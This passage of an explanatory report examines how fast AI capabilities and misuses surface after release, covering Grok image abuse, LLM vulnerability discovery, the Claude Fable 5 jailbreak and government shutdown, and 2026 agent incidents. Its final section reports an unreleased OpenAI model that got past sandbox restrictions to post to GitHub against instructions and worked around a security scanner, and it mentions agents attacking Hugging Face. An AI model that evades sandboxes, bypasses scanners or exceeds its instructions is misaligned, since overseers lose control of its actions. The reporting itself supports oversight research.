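The estimates vary widely, but the last three are within a factor of two of each other, although they used different samples and different definitions of a sexualised image. Copyleaks had looked only briefly, before the trend peaked. The campaign group worked from a random sample of 20,000 images and also estimated that about 23,000 of the 3 million appeared to show children. None of these figures is a count of victims, because a picture of someone in a bikini may show an invented person or someone who requested the image, and it is often unclear which. Even if only a small fraction of the images showed real people who had not agreed, tens of thousands of people would have been affected.

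X imposed its first restriction on 9 January, 16 days after the button appeared, by limiting Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. Everyone else could still produce images with Grok's separate app and website. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok on the site from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photos of themselves and colleagues, and in many cases told it that the subjects had not consented. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests.

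Governments acted at about the same time. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one of xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission began proceedings against X on 26 January. The two blocks immediately cut off access for users who had no way round them. The investigations put pressure on X, and the restriction of 14 January came two days after Ofcom's announcement, but X did not say that the investigation had caused it.

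The skill was foreseeable. In May 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that men were replying to women's photos on X and asking Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that Grok often responded with pictures of them in underwear. In August a reporter for *The Verge* got Grok's new video tool to produce a topless Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. xAI's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, and the company had seen users break that rule before it made the editing tool easier to reach.

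The lag is about a day if counted from the December button, but the public had already known since May, more than seven months earlier, that Grok could be misused to edit photos of women.

### Why these uses spread in days

| | Release | First public demonstration | Wide notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, photo location | 16 April 2025 | 16 or 17 April | By 18 April | None that limited it |
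| Gemini 2.0 Flash, watermark removal | 12 March 2025 | By about 15 March | 16 March | A statement only |
| Grok, sexualised edits | 24 December 2025 | About 25 December | By 2 January 2026 | 9 January |

Trying this took little money or effort. The software developer Simon Willison had a $20-a-month subscription and needed only one photo and one sentence to start o3 working out where the picture was taken. The model cropped the photo 25 times, which he thought was a little performative. Users did not have to supply worked examples, write code or know anything about geography.

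Success was also fairly common. If a model locates 15 per cent of photos precisely, about o3's rate in California, and thirty people each try one photo, the chance that all thirty fail is 0.85^30, or less than 1 per cent. With thousands of people trying on the first day, somebody was almost certain to have a startling result to post.

Users would also know at once that the result was startling, because people remember where they took their own photos and anyone can see that a watermark has disappeared. When someone shares a result, a reader can copy the request into the same app within a minute. Grok posted its answers in public threads, so other users could see how to make every edit.

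Harassers and people who didn't want to pay for stock photos also knew what they wanted before the models could supply it, whereas no one in 2020 was waiting for a model to do school maths step by step.

Ease of use can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o also needed only a photo and a sentence, and it was nearly as good as o3 at finding locations in TechCrunch's comparison, yet it had been available for 11 months without setting off a craze. o3 added visible reasoning, in which it zoomed in on details and weighed different interpretations of the architecture, and launch examples that showed users what to try. Grok's button did something similar by putting the request one tap away from everyone's photos.

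Press coverage also favours skills that users find quickly. Journalists are still writing about a new model in the week after its launch, so a skill found then becomes part of the news. The same skill found a year later is often reported in a research paper instead, as GPT-4V's was.

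## Finding software vulnerabilities: a skill recognised after months

It took people weeks or months to learn how well the models could find software vulnerabilities, although developers had been testing for the skill since at least 2023. Far fewer people can check a claim that a piece of software has a security flaw than can check a guess about where their own photo was taken, and models make many wrong claims about security flaws.

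A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner does not want, such as hand over data. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. When a program's maintainers learn of a flaw, they normally publish a corrected version, or patch, and the flaw gets a number and a short description in a public list called CVE. Owners often install patches late, so attackers can still use flaws on the list. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about.

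OpenAI tested GPT-4's ability to find software vulnerabilities before releasing it in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company hired outside security experts, who found that the model could explain some flaws if the code was short enough for it to read in one go, but did poorly at building exploits. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was less effective than existing tools at finding new flaws, and trained it to refuse malicious requests. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the skill, but nobody had established how well the model would do with better elicitation.

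### GPT-4 agents and known flaws

An agent is a model connected to software that carries out each action the model chooses, such as opening a web page or typing a command, and returns the result so the model can choose the next one. In February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4's release, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) reported that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 11 of 15 flaws on test websites. The agent had five tries at each flaw and no description of it.

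Two months later, much the same group from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign moved on to real software. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 known flaws in open-source programs, including WordPress add-ons and a Python library for astronomers. The CVE list rated more than half of them high or critical in severity. The researchers rebuilt the flawed software in an isolated environment and wrote an agent, only 91 lines long, that gave the model a browser, a command line and web search. They also gave the model the CVE description of each flaw.

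With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 per cent) in at least one of five tries. GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two standard scanning programs exploited none, though the scanners could not run on several of the flaws. GPT-4's average success rate for a single try was 40 per cent, so trying each flaw only once would probably have produced a score less than half as high. Each try cost about $3.50.

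When the researchers removed the descriptions, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. It tended to try variations of one type of attack instead of moving on to another.

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) gave a simpler explanation for the high score. He found exploits already on the web for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. Because the agent could search the web, it may just have fetched and adapted them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web search, the model failed to exploit it because the description left out a detail that the published exploits contain.

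Neither the study nor one failed attempt with a different set-up settles the matter. Fang and colleagues did not report how often the agent used published exploits, and they released neither their code nor the model's output. They had told OpenAI about the results before publishing, and the company asked them to keep the prompts private, which made the method harder to misuse but also harder to check. The Stack, a technology news site, showed the paper to Alex Bazhaniuk of the security firm Eclypsium, who said it contained "no real evidence".

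Rohlf's explanation fits the fall from 13 flaws to one, since without a description the agent would have had nothing specific to search for. If it is correct, the demonstration is less alarming, because the agent saved its user time by finding and running published exploits that the user could also have found online. Working out the exploits itself would have removed a much bigger obstacle for the user, and the study does not show which of these GPT-4 was doing.

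The 15 flaws were probably also an easy sample. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested three agents on flaws in web applications, and the best success rates were 25 per cent with a description of the flaw and 13 per cent without one.

Two years later, the evidence that models could build exploits themselves was much stronger. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners, had built 8 working exploits by studying 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company switched off their safeguards. These are the developer's own results, but the models started from patches rather than finished exploits, which is what Rohlf had asked to see.

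The lag for GPT-4 depends on the version. Fang and colleagues say that their model's training data ended on 6 November 2023, so they can't have used the original GPT-4, released that March. They probably tested GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on the same day. Their April 2024 study came five months after that announcement, rather than 13 months after release. The 13-month figure combines the original model's release date with a later model's score, the same problem as with GPT-3 and the reasoning prompts.

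### One unknown flaw among a hundred runs

OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April 2025, and a day later people were using it to work out where photos were taken. A notable security result with the model came five weeks after launch, on 22 May, when *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) described finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers.

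Heelan, an experienced vulnerability researcher, had already found a flaw while manually checking the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. To test o3 on this flaw, he gave the model about 3,300 lines of code containing it, said what general type of error to look for, and ran the same request 100 times.

o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false reports, which brings the total to 102, so he may have counted two reports from some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February, found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never found it.

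Heelan then gave o3 a larger body of code (about 12,000 lines), and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But in the other runs' output he noticed a report of a similar flaw he had not known about. The flaw was real, and NVD (2025), the US government's vulnerability database, published an entry for it on 20 May. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

A behaviour's elicitation probability is the chance that a single query produces it. In Heelan's smaller test it was about 8 per cent, so a tester who made ten attempts would have missed the flaw 43 per cent of the time (0.92^10). At 1 per cent, as in the larger test, the tester would have missed it 90 per cent of the time and might reasonably have concluded that the model couldn't find it.

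Heelan sent repeated requests to the model, without an agent or tools. But he chose which code to supply, explained how the program worked, and could tell a true report from dozens of false ones. He had no evidence that his instructions helped. He also learned from the model's report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate.

A reader pointed out that the new flaw closely resembled the one Heelan was using as a test. This is a fair objection to treating the case as proof that o3 could find any kind of flaw, because Heelan had already narrowed the search to the right part of the kernel and the right type of error. He replied that he found it more useful to think of the model as a source of random samples, and that it doesn't matter if 99 per cent of them are nonsense as long as you can verify the results.

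The discovery lag here is 36 days, which includes the time Heelan and the kernel's maintainers needed to deal with the flaw. People who find a zero-day customarily give the maintainers a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to issue a patch before they publish the details. Someone who has used a model to find serious flaws may therefore have good reason to keep quiet for three months. People who used o3 to work out where photos were taken had no similar reason to wait.

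### A dated map of the skill

Cases like these are hard to compare because people give the models different amounts of help and count success differently. *SoK*, the November 2026 survey by Amine Lbath and colleagues, puts them on common scales. It covers four tasks: finding a flaw, proving that it is real, writing a patch, and checking that a patch works.

The autonomy scale rates systems from A0 to A5 by how much of the work they leave to a person. At A0 the system contributes nothing, at A1 it gives advice, and at A2 it carries out steps that a person specifies. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but someone has to prepare each target or step in when the system gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target without help. At A5 it also chooses its own targets and works across many of them. A person checking the results afterwards doesn't count as help.

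The correctness scale measures the share of a system's results that hold up. If most fail, the level does not count. A system is "capable" if most hold up and "expert" if they hold up as often as an expert's would, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. A higher grade requires expert results on code that specialists had already examined for years. The scale leaves out flaws that a system misses, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains.

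These scales record a later point than a skill's first demonstration. In Heelan's test, o3 made 28 false reports and 8 true ones, which would not have counted at any level. The survey includes the 2024 study by Fang and colleagues only as benchmark evidence, which it leaves off its main map. Someone willing to sort through bad results can use a skill well before it reaches the map.

Lbath and colleagues collected about 53,000 sources, had AI agents read and score the relevant ones, and then reviewed the scores themselves. The result is 128 dated steps, each recording when a kind of system first reached a given level and grade. The main conclusions rest on the 85 steps backed by direct evidence from real software. Another 35 come from benchmarks, and 8 are inferences that a model could match a result someone had shown with another system.

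Two of the researchers first scored the 16 most recent entries themselves and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only 10. They then wrote down their scoring preferences, had the agents score everything again, and agreed on 15 of 16. The higher agreement is limited evidence that the scores are accurate, because by then the agents were following the reviewers' own rules. The survey has not been peer reviewed.

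In 2024 models mostly carried out single steps in processes that people had designed. The first agents to plan the whole search also appeared that year and found zero-days that received CVE numbers. Around June 2025 an agent built by the company XBOW reached A4. Companies running bug bounties on HackerOne had judged 72 per cent of its 886 closed reports genuine. In August a system for checking Android apps confirmed 97 per cent of the zero-days it reported.

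Patching took a few months longer. By October 2025 Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and maintainers had accepted fixes written by two other agents. So agents had found, proved and patched real flaws without help six months before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026.

Mythos Preview could find flaws in more difficult code than earlier models could. By May 2026 it was finding them in software that experts had examined for years, and independent firms confirmed 90.6 per cent of the 1,752 findings they assessed. The first A5 results came in July, when agents under test at OpenAI picked their own targets and attacked Hugging Face and others. Reports of similar events with models from other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, followed.

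Many of the sources are companies describing their own products, so *SoK* repeats the analysis using only results that give checkable details, such as named targets, or that an independent party has confirmed. With this restriction, finding and proving flaws reach A4 in August 2025 instead of June, because the XBOW figures came from the company. XBOW's staff had also reviewed the reports before submitting them.

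Under the stricter test, the date for patching stays at October 2025, but the date for checking patches moves from October 2025 to September 2026, and no public system reaches A4 at checking patches. The test still supports the claim that agents could find, prove and patch flaws unaided by October 2025, but not the claim that they could also reliably check their own patches by then.

### From the first system to open-weight models

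The same map shows how long each skill took to spread. All the dates below are for A4, which means working on a given target without help.

| Task and standard | First system of any kind | First public system | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws, capable | June 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Finding flaws, expert | August 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Proving flaws, capable | June 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
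| Proving flaws, expert | August 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Patching, capable | October 2025 | October 2025 | August 2026 (inferred) |
| Checking patches, capable | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 (benchmark only) |

The longest delay, almost 14 months, is for open-weight models at the expert standard. Lbath and colleagues call all the delays upper bounds. They date both the start and the end of each delay by the first documented use on real software, and a model may be able to do something for months before anyone uses it that way and publishes the result.

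Direct comparisons of models give shorter delays. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM 5.3 in August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. In Anthropic's test on browser engine flaws, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also put GLM 5.3 about four months behind the best American models. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed models about eight months later.

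Part of the longer delay comes from the software around the model. The survey counts an unreleased agent as private even if it runs on a model anyone can use. The measured delay for public systems can therefore continue until somebody releases comparable software, even though people with the right tools could already get the skill from a released model.

"Upper bound" is slightly too strong, because the true delay is longer than the measured one if a company had a working system before it published anything. Some of the figures also depend on very few sources. Without the earliest source, presumably the Android study of August 2025, the 9-month delay for public systems at the expert standard falls to about a week, because the next expert result dates from the same month as the first public one.

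People also disagree about how much an open model can do without guidance. AISLE, a security company, tested cheap open models on flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and some commentators took the results to mean that those models could do the same work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE asked the models only to describe how an attack might work, not to build and test one. The test also did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws in a large body of code without guidance. In Heelan's experiment, o3's success rate fell from 8 per cent to 1 per cent when he gave it more code to search, which supports this second point.

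Even so, the need for expertise has been shrinking. Forescout, a security company, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 could find and exploit flaws without complex prompts. Using AI models, its researchers found four zero-days in the program OpenNDS, including one they had missed when analysing it by hand. Forescout sells protection against attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes Heelan's later experiments, which also suggest that less expertise is needed. In them, agents using newer public models wrote working exploits for a zero-day, mostly in under an hour.

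Within about a month of GLM 5.3's release, outside evaluators published evidence that it could build exploits. They knew what to look for, had test software ready and could compare its results with Mythos Preview's. Together with the five weeks for o3, this suggests that specialists now need weeks to demonstrate this skill in a new model, although two cases are too few to establish a typical lag.

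### What public vulnerability records show

If agents can find flaws cheaply and accurately, the number of reported flaws should rise, and it has. The CVE list gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count almost quadrupled, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026.

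Where *SoK* could establish the age of the code, people were also reporting severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. The age is known for most flaws in the Linux kernel but for only 2 or 3 per cent of flaws elsewhere, so this finding covers a small part of the world's software.

The records do not show how much of this is due to AI. In 2025, only 268 entries credited an AI system with the discovery. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 did, which was still less than 3 per cent of the total. The true share is probably much higher, because most entries don't mention any tool. Other causes may also have contributed.

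Some evidence suggests that more people are finding flaws. In 2026, 70 per cent of credits went to people or organisations that had never received one before, up from 51 per cent in 2025. This would fit with public models having made the work easier for newcomers. But only 43 per cent of the year's entries name a finder, and the entries don't show how the newcomers found the flaws.

The surge has not visibly sped up attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have used. For flaws it listed within 90 days of their CVE entry, the median wait was between 2 and 5 days each year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Attackers have used AI agents, but no source has yet attributed a measurable share of break-ins to them.

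Vendors' median time to fix a flaw has hardly changed either. It stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026 in a sample of cases handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software companies. But that median counts only the flaws that vendors fixed, and many flaws reported in bulk to outside maintainers go unfixed. By November 2026 maintainers had fixed the flaws in 25 per cent of the 1,871 reports that Anthropic had passed to them after a security firm's review, and in 5 per cent of the 3,216 it had sent directly. Many of those reports are recent, and bulk reports from automated tools had low fix rates before language models too.

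Lbath and colleagues give two possible explanations for the steady attack figures. Defenders may be dealing with more flaws, and more severe ones, as quickly as before, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, at least in ways the catalogues record. The catalogues would miss a zero-day attack that nobody noticed, because CISA lists a flaw only when it has a CVE number and there is reliable evidence of an attack.

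## Claude Fable 5: three days from launch to shutdown

By June 2026 Anthropic claimed that its best model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. On Tuesday 9 June it began selling that model to the public, with safeguards meant to block the dangerous part of the skill. By Friday night, after an order from the US government, Anthropic had switched the model off for every customer.

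Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

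Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. If a request touched on a risky area of cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95 per cent of early sessions never triggered this switch. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers oversensitive, as what it called a safety margin, so they also blocked many requests that were probably harmless.

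Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before launch. That included a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, put the bounty at over 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests. However, a large user base spends thousands of hours with a model within minutes. Anthropic also said at launch that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak.

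### Two claims in three days

Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

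Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, made the key discovery while testing Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. The researchers found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

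Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning to raise the alarm. It is unclear whether Amazon had been testing on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

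Neither claim gives a clear measure of the discovery lag. Pliny published his evidence, but Anthropic disputed that it showed anything hazardous. Amazon took its report to Anthropic and the government rather than demonstrating its findings publicly. Both claims also concern the safeguards around the skill, not the skill itself, which Anthropic had advertised in April with Mythos Preview.

The case is also weak evidence that ordinary users find what testers miss. Amazon's people were specialists doing much the same work as the pre-launch testers, and Anthropic could in principle have asked them to do it a week earlier.

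### Friday 12 June

The two sides give different accounts of the day, and no published record shows which is right. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further detail. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

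Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 pm from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go abroad. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 pm. Its other models stayed available.

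Senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but on Tuesday the talks ended without agreement.

### Anthropic's account of the finding

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

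Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its first statement. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

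Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had only gotten the sort of help defenders routinely need.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about the method behind them. The model behind Fable 5 stood out for finding and exploiting flaws that other models could not, and reproducing a known result doesn't show whether Amazon's method could have unlocked that skill. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a direct test using unpatched real software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers who didn't know where the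 flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable with Amazon's method and others using the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the method had not unlocked anything that mattered.

### The government's account

The fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, a White House adviser, in an X post on Saturday 13 June that Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber skills of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. He said the government then "reluctantly" imposed the control and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as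 a cyberweapon, and argued that a way to access a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that none of this would have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". On this account, the issue that Friday was whether Anthropic should keep selling the model while it worked on a fix.

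In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

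Press reports suggest other motives. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak, but the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, wrote that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale, partly because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos more than officials expected. If so, Amazon's report may have hastened a decision that some officials already wanted. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

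### What the government never published

The government never published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, the evidence for the suspected Chinese access or the standard it used to judge the jailbreak serious enough to act on. Lutnick's letter was private, and the public learned its wording from journalists. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

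Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for most of this information on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Their twelve questions included what tests the decision was based on, whether the department had run the same tests on other companies' models, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

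The legal basis was also contested. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might serve the military intelligence of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A worldwide ban on foreign users also had no precedent. But the law firm accepted that the models' reported offensive skills gave the worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis in the public record.

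### The return

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing named organisations to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Customers around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist a new one. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the product somewhat worse for honest users.

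It made several promises to the government as well:

- Officials will get earlier access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share the new safeguards it builds in response.
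- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Ghaffary and Eastland saw Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which mentioned a pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" (*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report suspected cyber jailbreaks.

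Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the original order, and Kessler said CAISI is where the government assesses such risks. Perhaps CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong but not strong enough for a model this capable, though outsiders can't tell without its assessment.

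### How serious a jailbreak must be

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one gets the model to do something the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

Anthropic has begun to draft a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes someone beyond tools they could already get, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could learn the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparisons are right. It might score higher on the last, because Amazon's researchers had their result within two days of the launch and others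 could presumably have found it too. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the scores. Even for the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises immediate "preliminary mitigations" in its proposal but does not commit to withdrawing the model.

Anthropic's broader objection was that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. Many security experts agree that people can jailbreak every current model in some way. If they are right, and any jailbreak justifies a recall, no company can keep a model on sale.

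The government does not seem to have applied that rule, however. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not the same kind of threat because they fell short of Mythos. That implies a model had to have both a way past its safeguards and a Mythos-level skill behind them, and in June 2026 almost no model on the market met the second condition. More will soon. By August GLM 5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at browser exploits, and because its weights are open, nobody can recall it.

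During the standoff, the press reported that officials were demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass. If so, they settled for less, because Fable 5 returned with a fix for one bypass technique and Anthropic warned that people would find others. New releases slowed but did not stop. OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered its next model only to approved partners, and Anthropic put an upgraded Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September.

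Officials could also have defended the shutdown without claiming that the jailbreak was serious. On the Friday afternoon nobody could be sure how far Amazon's method reached, and a short pause to find out would have done much less harm than an attack on a bank. That argument weakens with each day the pause lasts. Companies and researchers were already relying on the model, some of them to find flaws in their own software, and they lost access to it for more than two weeks. The case for a pause also depends on somebody using the time to find out how far the method reaches and publishing the answer, and Anthropic published its side of that work.

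## The agent incidents of 2026: hazards before public release

The dispute over Fable 5 was about what customers could do with a model already on sale. Other models caused harm in 2026 while their developers were still training them, testing them, or using them only for the company's own work (internal deployment). An AI agent with internet access can reach outsiders' computers from inside the company that built it.

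The discovery lag doesn't work well for these cases, because a model that is never released has no release date to count from. A better measure is the detection lag, the time from an agent's act to the day its developer learned of it.

### The model OpenAI paused

Around May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the model then did things that the company's tests had not caught. Agents normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what they can reach. Earlier models usually stopped at those limits, but this one often kept looking for a way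 round them.

In one case, OpenAI staff had the model compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for results on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to stop it, then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited its method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders were therefore building on the work of a model they could not use, presumably without knowing that it had posted the work against its instructions.

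In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session rather than one action at a time, and that can pause the work and alert the user. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gave no figures, and the model would not necessarily repeat the same actions in a replay. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, including a command that timed out but would otherwise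 have stopped every process the model had permission to stop.

Staff regained limited access several weeks before the account was published, and OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since. It did not give dates for the original acts or the pause, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. The public learned of the problem only after OpenAI thought it had fixed it.

Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but asked why the old system had caught the behaviour only after it happened. He also pointed out that these escapes were discovered largely because the models were reporting finished work. If a model escaped for some other reason, people might never find out.

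OpenAI treated the episode as support for iterative deployment, its policy of widening access in steps. A day later, it reported a much worse incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The public first heard of the attack on 16 July, when Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had detected the intruder itself earlier that week, using a system in which language models help sort real alarms from routine noise. It had logged more than 17,000 actions by an autonomous agent system and reported the attack to law enforcement.

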